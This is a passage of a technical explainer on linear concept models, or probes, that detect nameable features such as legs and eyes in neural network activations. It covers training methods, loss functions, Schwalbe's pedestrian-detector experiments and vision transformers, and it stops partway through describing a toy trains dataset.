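# Linear concept models that read human-interpretable features from a neural network's activations

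## What a linear concept model is and how it is trained

A linear concept model is a small classifier that uses the activations of a trained neural network to estimate whether a feature that people can name is present in what the network is processing. The feature may be an eye in a photograph, an animal's stripes, or a high-stakes situation in a conversation with a chatbot. Researchers train only the classifier. The weights of the network under study, called the main network, stay fixed, so its outputs do not change.

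A concept here is any feature that people can name and label in examples. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a review of more than thirty methods for images, lists properties of a whole scene (rainy), complete objects (a person), parts of objects (a head, a leg), and materials, textures and colours. The interesting concepts are mostly those that the main network does not output. For example, a pedestrian detector outputs the locations of the pedestrians it finds, but no information about their legs. A leg is a partial feature, which is a concept that forms one part or aspect of what the main network classifies.

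The practical reason to train a concept model is to inspect the main network. An engineer who can read "eye" and "leg" from a detector's activations can compare the detector's behaviour with ordinary knowledge, such as Schwalbe's example that eyes usually belong to something that can move. How useful this is depends on how reliably concept models recognise parts of things, how many labelled examples they need compared with the main network, and how far they make the main network's decisions interpretable. A concept model may do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, it might find legs accurately after training on a few hundred labels, while the main network's decisions depend on something else.

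### Layers, activations and channels

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and usually passes each sum through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The weights are fixed after training, but the numbers a layer outputs, called its activations, depend on the input. A layer with 500 outputs turns each input into a list of 500 activations, which one can picture as a point in a 500-dimensional space.

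Convolutional networks, the standard design for images when this research began, arrange their activations in a grid. A filter, which is a small pattern of weights, slides across the picture and produces one number at each location. These numbers form a map called a channel. A layer has many filters, so each location in its output, called an activation map position, has a vector with one number per channel. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, examined ResNet-50, an image classifier for pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. Its last blocks of layers output a grid of 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 channels, so each picture gives 49 vectors of 2,048 numbers, or 100,352 activations in all. Each position corresponds to a square of about 32 by 32 pixels, but its activations depend on a wider area.

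### Why one unit rarely stands for one concept

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested how far each concept has a unit of its own (in a convolutional layer, a unit is one channel). They assembled Broden, a collection of images in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, many of them outlined pixel by pixel. For every unit, they set a threshold that its activations exceed at only 0.5% of all positions in the collection. They then enlarged the unit's activation map to the size of the image and compared the regions above the threshold with the human outlines of each concept. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap score exceeded 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. This cutoff is lenient, but the ranking of the networks they compared stayed stable when they changed it.

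Many units passed. In AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers, units for colours and textures dominated the first two layers, and more units for objects and parts appeared in the fifth. The automatic labels were decent but not as good as human ones. In the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes, human raters agreed on a meaning for 194 of 256 units. For those units, they accepted the automatic labels 71% of the time and human-written labels 91% of the time. In the first layer, these rates were 37% and 82%.

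Bau and colleagues then tested whether the match between units and concepts was an artifact of their search. They applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of the fifth layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones. A rotation loses no information, and a network that undoes it in the next layer computes the same outputs as before. But the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, so training does seem to align some concepts with single units.

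A single channel can represent some concepts, but not most of those a person might ask about. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) argue in *Net2Vec* that a layer usually has far fewer channels than there are concepts needed to interpret a complex scene, so it must represent at least some of them through combinations of channels. For example, AlexNet's fifth layer has 256 channels, while the Broden dataset alone has 1,197 concepts. One channel can also respond to several concepts, as does a channel in that layer that responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. Those concepts share a theme that can be named, but Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, point to superposition, in which single units respond to mixtures of unrelated patterns.

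Individual neurons in language models can be useful objects of study. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the neurons in one type of layer form as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that decompose activations into a larger number of rarely active features. But someone who needs a detector for a particular concept, such as a knee, still cannot count on finding a single neuron for it.

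A linear concept model can use any weighted combination of units. A single unit is a special case because, as Fong and Vedaldi note, choosing one channel amounts to giving it a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0. The rotation that removed most of the matches in Network Dissection would not change the best fit a linear concept model can achieve, because rotating the weights along with the activations keeps every weighted sum the same.

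### The training procedure

The recipe is much the same whether the main network processes pictures, chess positions or text.

1. Choose a concept. It need not appear among the labels on which the main network was trained, and the examples can come from a different collection.

2. Gather examples with the concept and examples without it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, set pictures of a concept against random pictures. The second group needs as much thought as the first: if every striped animal stands on grass and no other picture contains grass, a classifier can separate the groups by the grass. Pictures without a concept also tend to outnumber pictures with it, so Fong and Vedaldi drew from the two groups with equal probability during training.

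3. Run all the examples through the main network and store the activations of one layer. Storage saves a good deal of time, because fitting a classifier takes many passes over the same examples. Alain and Bengio could process about 100 images a second when they ran ResNet-50 afresh, and about 6,000 a second when they read its stored activations from disk.

4. Shrink the activations if there are too many. Some early layers of Inception v3, another image classifier, output a few million numbers per picture, and a single probe for such a layer can take up several gigabytes. Alain and Bengio either pooled each channel over all positions, which leaves one number per channel, or kept a fixed random sample of 1,000 activations.

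5. Fit a linear classifier that separates the stored activations of the two groups. With the usual loss function this is a convex problem, which means that there are no poor local solutions in which the fitting could get stuck.

6. Test the classifier on examples that played no part in the fitting. Kim and colleagues held back a test set one third the size of the training set. This step is not a formality. A linear classifier with 2,048 weights can as a rule split 200 training images into any two groups whatever, including groups drawn by lot, so a perfect score on the training examples may mean nothing.

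7. Repeat the fitting and the test for other layers, and compare the scores.

Comparing layers often gives the most informative result. When Alain and Bengio fitted classifiers after each of the sixteen blocks of ResNet-50, the error on new images fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last, rising at only one block, by one percentage point. Their classifiers predicted the same 1,000 categories that ResNet-50 was trained to predict, so the steady improvement towards the output is perhaps not very surprising. The pattern differs between concepts. Kim and colleagues could read colours well at every depth, while their scores for objects improved in the later layers. Because no layer is best for every concept, an analyst who tests only one may wrongly conclude that a concept is absent.

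### The formula and a worked example

For a concept that is either present or absent, the model is

p = sigmoid(w·a + b)

Here a is the vector of activations, w is a vector with one weight for each activation, and b, the bias, is a number that sets how much evidence the model requires. The product w·a is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, so p can serve as the estimated probability that the concept is present.

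Take a layer with three channels, and suppose that a picture gives a = (2, 0, 1), while training has produced w = (0.8, −0.5, 0.3) and b = −1. Then

w·a + b = (0.8 × 2) + (−0.5 × 0) + (0.3 × 1) − 1 = 0.9

and sigmoid(0.9) is about 0.71. The model leans towards "present", mainly on the strength of the first channel. The second channel has a negative weight and therefore counts as evidence against the concept, but it is silent in this picture. Had its activation been 2 as well, the sum would have dropped to −0.1 and p to about 0.48.

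Training adjusts w and b until the estimated probabilities fit the labels. The usual penalty for one example is −ln(p) if the concept is present and −ln(1 − p) if it is absent. For the picture above, the penalty is 0.34 if the label is "present" and 1.24 if it is "absent". If the label is "absent", training lowers each weight in proportion to its channel's activation, so the first weight drops twice as far as the third and the second does not change. Many small corrections like this, over all the examples, produce the final weights.

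The weight vector w is the concept vector. The points where p equals 0.5 form a flat boundary in the space of activations (a line if there are two channels, a plane if there are three), and w is perpendicular to that boundary. Moving a point in the direction of w raises the score faster than moving it in any other direction. Shifting the example's activations by one unit along w raises p from 0.71 to about 0.87. Kim and colleagues, who named a vector obtained this way a "concept activation vector", use such shifts to test whether the main network's output responds to a concept.

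### One answer for the input or one for every position

For a convolutional layer, the vector *a* can be defined in more than one way. One option is to give a single answer for the whole image. Kim and colleagues flatten the grid, so that every channel at every position becomes a separate entry in one long vector. For the last layers of ResNet-50, that would take 100,352 weights. Averaging each channel over all positions reduces the number to 2,048 but weakens the signal from small partial features. An eye that activates a channel at one of 49 positions contributes only 1/49 of that activation to the average.

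The other option is to apply the same small model separately at every position in the activation map. The model then has 2,048 weights, one per channel, and outputs 49 probabilities, one per position. Marking the positions where p exceeds 0.5 and enlarging the result to the size of the picture gives a concept mask, a map of where the concept is. Schwalbe points out that programmers implement this as a 1×1 convolution, and some later methods use a window wider than one position to take in the surroundings. Training a model that locates the concept takes more labelling work, since someone has to outline the leg in each training picture instead of ticking a box. The grid also limits how finely the mask can follow an outline, and on a 7 by 7 grid an eye may be much smaller than a single cell.

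For a whole-input model the share of correct answers is a natural score. A mask needs a measure of overlap, and the common one is set IoU, short for intersection over union. For each picture one counts the pixels that lie in both the predicted and the labelled mask (the intersection) and the pixels that lie in at least one of them (the union). Then one adds up each count over all pictures before dividing:

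set IoU = (sum of intersections) / (sum of unions)

Suppose a leg covers 100 pixels in one picture, and the model marks 90 pixels, 80 of them on the leg. The intersection is 80 and the union is 110. In a second picture, a distant leg covers 10 pixels and the model marks none, so the intersection is 0 and the union is 10. Set IoU divides the total intersection by the total union, which gives 80/120, or about 0.67. The mean of the two pictures' separate scores would be only about 0.36, because the miss in the second picture would count as much as the good match in the first. Set IoU therefore penalizes a model only slightly for missing small instances if it finds the large ones.

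Two published scores may also differ in which pictures they include. Fong and Vedaldi sum only over pictures that contain the concept, so if the concept is "leg", a mask drawn in a picture without legs does not lower the score. Bau and colleagues include every picture that has labels of the same general category, such as parts, so a mask drawn in one of these pictures lowers the score if the picture has no legs.

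### Why the model stays linear

Researchers give two reasons for using a linear model even though a more elaborate classifier would often score higher. The first is that a linear model's weights can be read as a direction, a single vector that summarizes how the concept relates to the layer. This allows researchers to use simple geometry. The angle between the vectors for "dog" and "cat" measures how similarly the layer represents them, and shifting activations along a vector is a well-defined experiment. A classifier with several layers of its own has no single direction for the concept and would itself need explaining.

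The second reason is that a linear model has little power to work the concept out by itself. Alain and Bengio start from the data processing inequality, a result in information theory. A layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, so it cannot contain more information about the picture than the earlier layer did. A strong enough classifier, such as the main network itself, could therefore in principle find out from the raw pixels anything about legs that can be found out from a late layer. Success with a powerful concept model would thus reveal little about the layer under study, since the concept model might have done the recognition on its own. The layers differ in how accessible the information is. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of its computer file as hexadecimal digits. The printout contains at least as much information,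 but only the photograph lets a person react to the lion in time.

A weighted sum can extract little from badly arranged information. For example, it cannot detect a concept that is present if and only if exactly one of two channels is active. If a linear model detects a concept well on new examples, the layers before it have presumably done most of the computation needed to recognize that concept.

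Even a linear model can benefit from layers that have learned nothing. Alain and Bengio fitted linear classifiers to a small handwritten-digit network before training, when its weights were random, and the error still fell from 8% to 2% along the layers. A good score therefore needs a baseline for comparison, and later researchers devised tests of whether the concept model computes the concept itself instead of reading it from the activations. A poor score can also mislead, because a layer might represent a concept in a form that no weighted sum can pick up. Fong and Vedaldi acknowledge this as a limit of their method.

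Neither of the two reasons shows whether the main network uses the direction that the concept model found. The main network finished training before the concept model existed, and its later layers need not use that direction. In *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, a survey of work on images and text, Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) repeat the warning that such a classifier may detect only a correlation between the activations and the concept.

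### Origins and neighbouring methods

Alain and Bengio named the linear classifier probe in 2016, though they credit a 2011 study with fitting linear classifiers to the transformed features of separate layers. They compared probes to thermometers that measure a network at many points without disturbing it. They probed for the categories the network was trained to output, but noted that probes could test for any other factor. In 2017, Network Dissection compared individual units with labelled concepts. Two methods then combined linear models with labelled concepts: Net2Vec, which learns a weight for every channel and can draw masks, and TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which measures how strongly a network's output depends on a concept. Schwalbe dates both to 2018 and treats them as the cornerstones of the field. Research on language models kept the word "probe", often for classifiers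 that choose among several labels, such as parts of speech, whereas the methods for images fit one yes-or-no model per concept.

A concept model applies the same test for a named feature to every input. A heatmap, by contrast, highlights the pixels that mattered most for one decision about one picture, and the viewer has to guess what about those pixels mattered. Concept models also differ from unsupervised feature discovery, for which sparse autoencoders are the best-known tool. Unsupervised methods find directions that people must interpret afterwards, while a concept model starts with a name and labels, so it cannot find a concept that nobody thought to label.

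## Finding body parts inside image classifiers and a person detector

A concept model can find a leg only if the main network's activations differ between legs and everything else. They may not, because a network trained to label photographs "horse" or "person" receives no labels for legs and could classify the photographs correctly from fur, colour or the grass in the background.

### Part detectors in networks trained without part labels

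In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2016), Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari counted the object parts that a convolutional network forms detectors for. They mainly studied a version of AlexNet trained first to classify images and then to detect 20 kinds of object. They compared its filters with the object parts that people had outlined in PASCAL-Part, a collection of photographs. After they discarded very small and very rare parts, 105 parts from 16 kinds of object remained.

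Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues treated every filter as a possible detector of every part. Each local peak in a filter's activation map counted as one detection. They took its location from the peak's receptive field, which is the region of the picture that can influence that activation. Receptive fields are square, and in the fifth layer they cover most of the object, so the researchers fitted a regression for each pair of filter and part to move and resize the square to better match the part's true box. A detection was correct if its box overlapped a true one with an IoU of at least 0.4. They scored each detector by average precision, which is high if it finds most instances of a part and raises few false alarms.

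The test was generous because it used the network's own training pictures, cropped to the object, and a search algorithm chose the best combination of filters for each part. Even so, only 34 of the 105 parts exceeded an average precision of 30% in the fifth layer. A horse's torso reached 72% and a person's head 58%, but a person's arm reached only 13%, a horse's ear 7% and a person's foot 3%. The result looks better if false alarms are ignored, since some combination of filters found more than half of the instances for 71 parts.

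Average precision tended to rise with a part's relative size (a correlation of 0.7) and with its importance for recognizing the object (0.65). Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues measured importance by blacking out one part at a time and recording how far the score for the correct category fell. The two explanations are hard to separate, because large parts also tended to matter most for recognition. But size does not fully explain the results, since bicycle wheels and people's heads are fairly small and still scored around 60%.

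The training task also affected the results. The mean average precision over all parts in the fifth layer was 24.2% for the AlexNet trained to detect objects, 23.2% for one trained only to classify images, and 18.1% for one trained to recognize scenes. The lower score for the scene network is plausible, since a network can often distinguish a beach from a street without representing legs or wheels well.

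In a second experiment, two annotators looked at the ten strongest responses of each filter for each kind of object. On average, they linked only 7% of the filters to a part. However, only about 9 of the 256 filters strongly affected the score for any one category, and 40% of those responded to a part. Switching off these few filters lowered the score more than switching off all the others. Parts therefore contributed a good deal to the network's decisions, although the annotators could find no meaning for most of its filters.

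Choosing a combination of filters raised the mean average precision from 19.0% for the best single filter to 24.2%. These combinations were unions, so a detection by any chosen filter counted as a detection by the group. Every extra filter adds false alarms, and with all 256 filters the score fell to 9.2%. A weighted sum avoids this problem because it can require several filters to respond together and can count some responses as evidence against the part.

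Wang, Zhang and colleagues had already compared single channels with a weighted sum of channels in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs* (2015). They used VGG16, a deeper image classifier than AlexNet, and labelled points on vehicles, such as the wheels and headlights of cars. On cars, the best single channel for each point reached a mean average precision of 0.38. Clusters of activation vectors, found without labels, reached 0.45, and a linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.58. For motorbikes, the scores were 0.35, 0.45 and 0.56. Looking only for single channels that detect parts thus underestimates how much information about parts a layer's activations contain.

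### Net2Vec and its trouble with parts

Fong and Vedaldi's Net2Vec produces concept masks with a 1×1 convolution, which computes a weighted sum of the channels at each position in the activation map, using the same weights everywhere. Before summing, it applies the threshold from Network Dissection, which sets the top 0.5% of each channel's activations to 1 and the rest to 0.

Fong and Vedaldi trained a linear model to combine channels for each of the 682 Broden concepts that had outlines. The combination did at least as well as the best single channel for 92% of the concepts in AlexNet's first layer and 76% in its fifth. Combining channels raised scores five- to sixfold in networks trained without human labels, for example by tracking moving objects in videos, and two- to fourfold in networks trained on labelled categories. This suggests that concepts are spread over more channels in networks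 trained without labels.

Combinations of channels scored lower than single channels mainly for two kinds of concept. Some had only 10 to 100 training pictures, so the weights overfitted to those pictures. Others covered less than 1% of the image on average, as many parts do, and training on them was unstable. When Fong and Vedaldi kept only the channels with the largest weights, the average score for parts peaked at 8 of the 256 channels, while the score for colours kept rising up to 128.

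Schwalbe (2021), in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, notes that Net2Vec's average set IoU for parts was below 0.05, and obtained similar values when repeating the experiment. A model can reach such a score with a mask that marks every pixel of every picture. If legs cover 4% of the pixels, for example, that mask has a set IoU of 0.04. It uses no information from the activations, so a score this low is not evidence that a layer represents legs.

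### Why the loss function matters for small concepts

A small concept covers so few pixels that a model trained with the ordinary loss function, which penalizes errors on all pixels equally, can achieve a low loss by marking nothing. Net2Vec therefore weights errors on the concept's pixels by the average share of pixels outside the concept, and errors on other pixels by the average share inside it. If legs cover 4% of the picture on average, an error on a leg pixel has a weight of 0.96 and an error elsewhere has a weight of 0.04.

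This removes the advantage of marking nothing, but it makes false alarms cheap. Schwalbe used a different penalty, the Dice loss, which measures overlap directly:

Dice loss = 1 − 2 × (sum of M × P) / (sum of M + sum of P)

Here M is the labelled mask, which is 1 at every pixel of the concept and 0 elsewhere, and P is the predicted mask, which has a value between 0 and 1 at every pixel. The loss is 0 if the two masks are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The table compares four masks that a model might draw for a picture of 10,000 pixels in which a leg covers 400. For simplicity, the third column adds up the weights of the wrong pixels instead of giving the full class-weighted loss.

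| Mask | Set IoU | Weighted errors | Dice loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel | 0.04 | 384 | 0.92 |
| No pixel | 0 | 384 | 1.00 |
| 390 leg pixels and 2,000 others | 0.16 | 90 | 0.72 |
| 300 leg pixels and 100 others | 0.60 | 100 | 0.25 |

With class weights, marking everything gives exactly the same loss as marking nothing. The large, loose mask has a slightly lower loss than the tight one, although the tight one overlaps far better with the leg. The Dice loss ranks the four masks in the same order as set IoU.

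The class-weighted penalty alone does not explain why training ended at full masks, because it is still much lower for either of the partial masks than for a full one. The optimization probably contributed. Schwalbe replaced plain gradient descent with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. Schwalbe also used 8 pictures per training step instead of 64 and raised the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.001. Training then took at most 5 passes over the data, compared with 30 in Net2Vec. Schwalbe compared these settings on AlexNet and VGG16 with the original Broden pictures, so the improvement does not come from better labels. Replacing the original class weights with ones recalculated for each small batch of pictures also worked, which suggests that the Dice loss was not the only remedy.

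Schwalbe also dropped the thresholding of activations. Finding the top 0.5% of a channel's activations requires holding its activations for the whole dataset in memory, which is impractical for large networks. Leaving the step out made no noticeable difference to the test scores.

### Legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes in three networks

Schwalbe's practical interest was pedestrian detection for automated driving. The study covered three main networks. AlexNet and VGG16 were trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 categories. Mask R-CNN, a larger network, was trained to detect people and other everyday objects in MS COCO, a collection of photographs of ordinary scenes. In Mask R-CNN, Schwalbe examined the layers of the backbone, which processes the picture in successive stages, and of the feature pyramid, which combines coarse and fine activation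 maps.

The five concepts were leg, arm, foot, hand and eye. MS COCO has no outlines of these parts, so Schwalbe generated the masks from its keypoints, which are labelled positions of joints and facial features. Schwalbe drew each leg or arm as a line through its joints and each eye as a dot. Hands and feet have no keypoints, so Schwalbe used dots on the wrists and ankles instead. The width of the lines and dots was 2.5% of the person's estimated height in the picture, or of the picture's height if no estimate was possible.

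With these labels, the concept models drew masks that clearly followed the body parts. Their scores hardly varied across the five rounds of training on different portions of the data. Schwalbe judged the results convincing for every concept in Mask R-CNN, and for all but hands and feet in the two smaller networks. Later layers generally gave the best results, despite their coarser activation maps. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also found that their part detectors improved with depth.

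Mask R-CNN did significantly better than AlexNet and VGG16. Schwalbe suggests that body parts may require larger networks, but the comparison cannot establish this because Mask R-CNN had also learned to detect people, had trained on pictures from the same collection as the concept labels, and received pictures of 400 by 400 pixels instead of 224 by 224. The training task alone might explain part of the gap, since Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found that an AlexNet trained on scenes had learned much less about parts than one trained to detect objects.

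### How similar the concept vectors of different parts are

The usual measure of the angle between two concept vectors is cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (v·w) / (|v| × |w|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In a layer with 512 channels, such as the last convolutional layers of VGG16, two random directions rarely have a similarity above 0.1 or below −0.1.

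Schwalbe found no negative similarities among the vectors for the five body parts. Hand and arm were close, as were foot and leg, and the eye differed most from the rest. The vectors moved further apart in the later layers, which may be one reason the parts were easier to find there.

An engineer could use such comparisons to check whether a network's representation agrees with common sense. Here it does, but the labels may account for some of the agreement. The "hand" mask is centred on the wrist, where the line marking the arm ends, so the two masks overlap. The foot and leg masks overlap at the ankle in the same way. Models trained on overlapping masks should have similar weights. All five models also have to separate people from the background, which would push their similarities above zero even if the network did not represent how body parts are related.

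The similarities also depend on the training method. For models that draw masks, Fong and Vedaldi found that the concepts closest to "dog" in AlexNet's fifth layer were cat (0.81) and horse (0.73). For models that only estimate whether a concept is present in the picture, the closest were muzzle (0.73) and paw (0.65). A muzzle anywhere in the picture is good evidence of a dog, but a model that has to outline the dog needs channels that respond all over its body, and those channels also respond to cats. A high similarity can therefore mean that two things look alike or that they occur together.

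### Near and distant people

Pedestrians appear at different sizes depending on their distance from the camera. If a network represented the legs of near and distant people differently, a concept model trained mostly on one size might miss the other, and the network might be less reliable at some distances. Schwalbe tested for this difference with the same five body parts.

MS COCO does not record how far people are from the camera, so Schwalbe estimated each person's full height in pixels from the distances between keypoints. The estimates used formulas from drawing manuals and archaeology that relate the length of a limb or face to body height, assuming a real height of 1.7 metres. When limbs gave different estimates, Schwalbe used the largest, because a limb that points towards the camera looks too short. The method produced an estimate for about 46% of the labelled people.

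The estimates placed each person in one of four distance categories, based on the person's height relative to the picture: far (0.2 to 0.38), middle (0.38 to 0.71), close (0.71 to 1.33) and very close (1.33 to 2.5). A value above 1 means the whole body would not fit in the picture. Only the first three categories had enough examples, with more than 10,000 for each body part in the training pictures and 300 in the test pictures.

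Schwalbe first took the models trained on all sizes and tested them on each size category separately. The scores differed between categories, but by no more than Schwalbe expected from the measure itself. On a coarse grid, an error of one cell is a larger share of a small leg than of a large one, and a test set of distant people has no large legs to offset this. The expected size of this effect is a matter of judgement, so the test could have missed a moderate bias.

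The next experiment compared these models, which were trained on all sizes, with others trained on a single size. Specialized training sometimes made the results worse, whereas a specialized model should do better on its own size if the network used a separate representation for each size. In the layers with the best scores, the specialized models' concept vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the vector trained on all sizes. The vector for distant people differed most from it.

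A similarity of 0.7 is far above chance, but it corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so the vectors are related but not identical. Some similarity is expected because the general model's training data included the examples of each size. Schwalbe tried to reconstruct the general vector as a weighted sum of the specialized ones. The best reconstructions reached a similarity of at most 0.95, so Schwalbe concluded that training on single sizes loses some information.

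Size might also matter because a 1×1 convolution covers only one position at a time, so a model that uses one might recognize the texture of trousers instead of the shape of a leg. For AlexNet and VGG16, Schwalbe therefore trained models with windows matched to the typical size of each part, such as 30% of the person's height by 10% for a leg. The larger windows improved some scores but rarely changed which layer was best. They also give the weights for an eye and a leg different shapes, which prevents comparing them by angle.

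Within the tested range of sizes, one linear model per body part worked about as well as separate models for each size. This supports a limited form of size invariance, but it does not show that the activations for near and distant legs are identical. The experiments also do not show that Mask R-CNN detects distant pedestrians as reliably as near ones, because Schwalbe scored the concept models and not the detector's own output. They excluded people shorter than a fifth of the picture, who may be the hardest for a car to detect.

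### Coarse grids and approximate labels

Small parts can score low even if a network represents them well, because the grid of activations is coarse. VGG16's last convolutional layer divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 14 by 14 positions, so each position corresponds to a square of 16 by 16 pixels. Even if a person is as tall as the picture, the dot that Schwalbe used for an eye is less than 6 pixels wide and covers about 25 pixels. A model that marks only the correct square marks 256 pixels, so its IoU is only about 0.1. Smooth enlargement can shrink the marked area somewhat, but the IoU still cannot come close to 1.

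Results from Net2Vec support the same conclusion. Fong and Vedaldi found that GoogLeNet, another image classifier, did worse than VGG16 when they used GoogLeNet's last layer, which has a 7 by 7 grid, but better when they used an earlier layer with a 14 by 14 grid. GoogLeNet evidently contained the information about the concepts, but the grid of its last layer was too coarse to show where they were.

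Labels drawn from keypoints add their own errors. For a person 1.7 metres tall, a line 2.5% of body height in width is about 4 centimetres wide, which is thinner than most legs. If a leg is three times as wide as its line, a mask that outlines the leg perfectly has an IoU of only a third. The problem is worse for hands because the labelled dot lies on the wrist, so a model that marked the palm and fingers precisely would score close to zero. Because the models train on the same labels, they can learn to mark the wrist or the middle of the leg, but their grid is too coarse for such a narrow mark. Schwalbe also lists noisy labels and low resolution as possible reasons for the weak results on hands and feet.

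The scores are therefore more useful for comparing layers with grids of similar size than for measuring how well a network represents hands. One could test whether a model locates hands at all by counting how often its strongest response falls near a hand, as Wang and colleagues did for vehicle parts.

### Parts in vision transformers

Most of the large vision networks that researchers now study are transformers. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches, usually 14 or 16 pixels wide, and computes one vector per patch in every layer. An operation called attention adds information from the other patches to each patch's vector. A concept model can treat the patches like positions in an activation map. *Concept Embedding Analysis* describes Net2Vec only for convolutional networks, but *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025) also applies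 it to the outputs of transformer layers in studying how much concept models depend on backgrounds.

The recipe has become a routine test. *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) evaluates frozen transformers by training a single 1×1 convolution on their patch vectors and enlarging the result to the size of the picture. *DINOv3* (2025) introduces a transformer trained on images without labels and reports a similar linear test on a grid of 1,024 patches. Its largest version scored higher than its predecessor, DINOv2, on all three segmentation benchmarks. On the hardest one, its mean IoU (the average IoU across categories) was 55.9%, against 49.5% for DINOv2. The categories are whole objects and regions of a scene, so the test does not directly measure how well parts can be found.

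Other evidence also suggests that transformers represent parts. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes 6,600 features that researchers extracted from three vision transformers with sparse autoencoders and labelled by hand. Features in early layers were mostly for colours and lines, and features for parts of objects became more common with depth. One feature in a middle layer responded to the foreheads of many different animals. Single neurons were harder to interpret than these features at every depth, which is another reason to read concepts from combinations of units. The later layers seem to be the best place to look, as in Schwalbe's convolutional networks. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025), linear concept vectors in a model that processes images and text most often worked best at 78% to 90% of its depth, though the concepts were not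 specifically parts.

Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, tested 2,840 labelled body parts of people and animals. They studied systems in which a language model receives patch vectors from CLIP, a vision transformer trained on captioned pictures. Without training a concept model, they multiplied the patch vectors inside the language model by its output matrix, which converts a vector into a score for every word in the vocabulary. They then checked how high the correct word, such as "tail", ranked. The average was about 0.8 or higher on a logarithmic scale from 0 for the last rank to 1 for the first. With a vocabulary of 32,000 entries, 0.8 is roughly eighth place. The score uses only the best patch within each part, so it does not show that every patch of a tail can be recognized as a tail.

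In the same study, Takishita and colleagues tested how much this recognition depends on the surroundings by blocking attention between a part and the rest of the picture in both networks. The scores dropped sharply, although a person's leg remained recognizable in one of their examples. A patch that shows only brown fur could belong to many parts of an animal, so its vector has to include information about where the patch lies on the body. A concept model can therefore find a part in a transformer partly by its context, so success on a patch does not mean that the patch's pixels were sufficient.

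Patches cause the same problem with outlines as the grids of convolutional networks. Rawlekar and Gupta (2026), in *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery*, examined more than 26,000 patches from objects and found that those lying across the boundary between two parts had less distinct features and were assigned to a part with less certainty. To fix this, they first divide the picture along visible edges and then average the features within each region.

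Patch vectors can contain part structure that is not easy to extract. Yang, Neskovic and colleagues (2026), in *RATS! Patches Talk Through Registers*, grouped patches into parts without part labels. On PartImageNet, a collection of images with outlined parts, the groups reached a mean IoU of 33% for a medium-sized DINOv3. A transformer that they designed to form such groups reached 41% with the same number of groups, and 49% with sixteen times as many. These figures are weak evidence of what a linear model trained with part labels could achieve, because such a model learns from the labels which directions to use and does not have to discover the groups.

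*Sapiens2* (2026), which introduces a family of transformers trained on about a billion pictures of people, gives the most direct recent figures for the human body. One of its tests trained a small decoder on each of several frozen vision networks to assign pixels to 29 classes of body parts and items such as glasses. The largest DINOv3, with 6.7 billion weights, reached a mean IoU of 67.6%, and the largest Sapiens2, with 5.1 billion, reached 69.6%. Larger networks did not always score higher. The smallest DINOv3 in the comparison, with 0.11 billion weights, scored 62.6%, while PE-H, which is from a different family and has almost six times as many weights, scored 45.8%. As with AlexNet ten years earlier, how a network was trained greatly affected how well it represented parts.

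These scores are not comparable with Schwalbe's, because the test pictures had proper outlines instead of lines between joints, and the activation maps were much finer. *Sapiens2* also describes the decoder as lightweight but doesn't say it is linear, so the decoder may account for some of the success. Still, the results show that current vision networks contain enough information to locate many body parts without any change to their weights. The largest Sapiens2 did better, reaching 82.5%, after its developers fine-tuned it for the task. They combined a class-weighted loss with the Dice loss to sharpen the boundaries between parts.

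These features are good enough that some methods no longer train a classifier for each part. *One-shot In-context Part Segmentation* (2025) compares pixel by pixel the features of a new picture with those of a single picture whose parts are labelled. The features come from DINOv2 and an image generator.

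## Toy trains and the number of labels a concept model needs

Schwalbe had more than 10,000 labelled examples of each body part. An engineer inspecting a network for a new concept seldom has that many. In *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI* (2021), de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite tested what concept models can learn from at most about a thousand labelled images, and compared them with networks that learn the same concepts directly from the images.

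### Three networks for three types of train

*Explainable Abstract Trains Dataset* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Krippahl and Leite, 2020) describes a collection of 500,000 simple, computer-generated drawings of trains, each 152 by 152 pixels. Each image shows a locomotive with one to four wagons in front of a random fragment of a photograph. The wagons differ in length, walls, roofs and wheels, and may have shapes such as circles or hexagons inside. The generator also tilts the trains and leaves out up to 10% of their pixels as noise. Every image has 39 yes-or-no labels, taken either from the generator's settings or from logical rules applied to those settings.

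A wagon with at least one circle inside is a passenger car, one with only other shapes is a freight wagon, and one with no shapes is an empty wagon. A reinforced car has two walls on each side. The rules define three types of train:

- Type A is either a war train, which has a reinforced car and a passenger car, or an empty train, whose wagons are all empty.
- Type B is either a passenger train, which has a long passenger car or at least two passenger cars, or a long freight train. A long freight train has at least two freight wagons, and either two long wagons or three wagons of any length.
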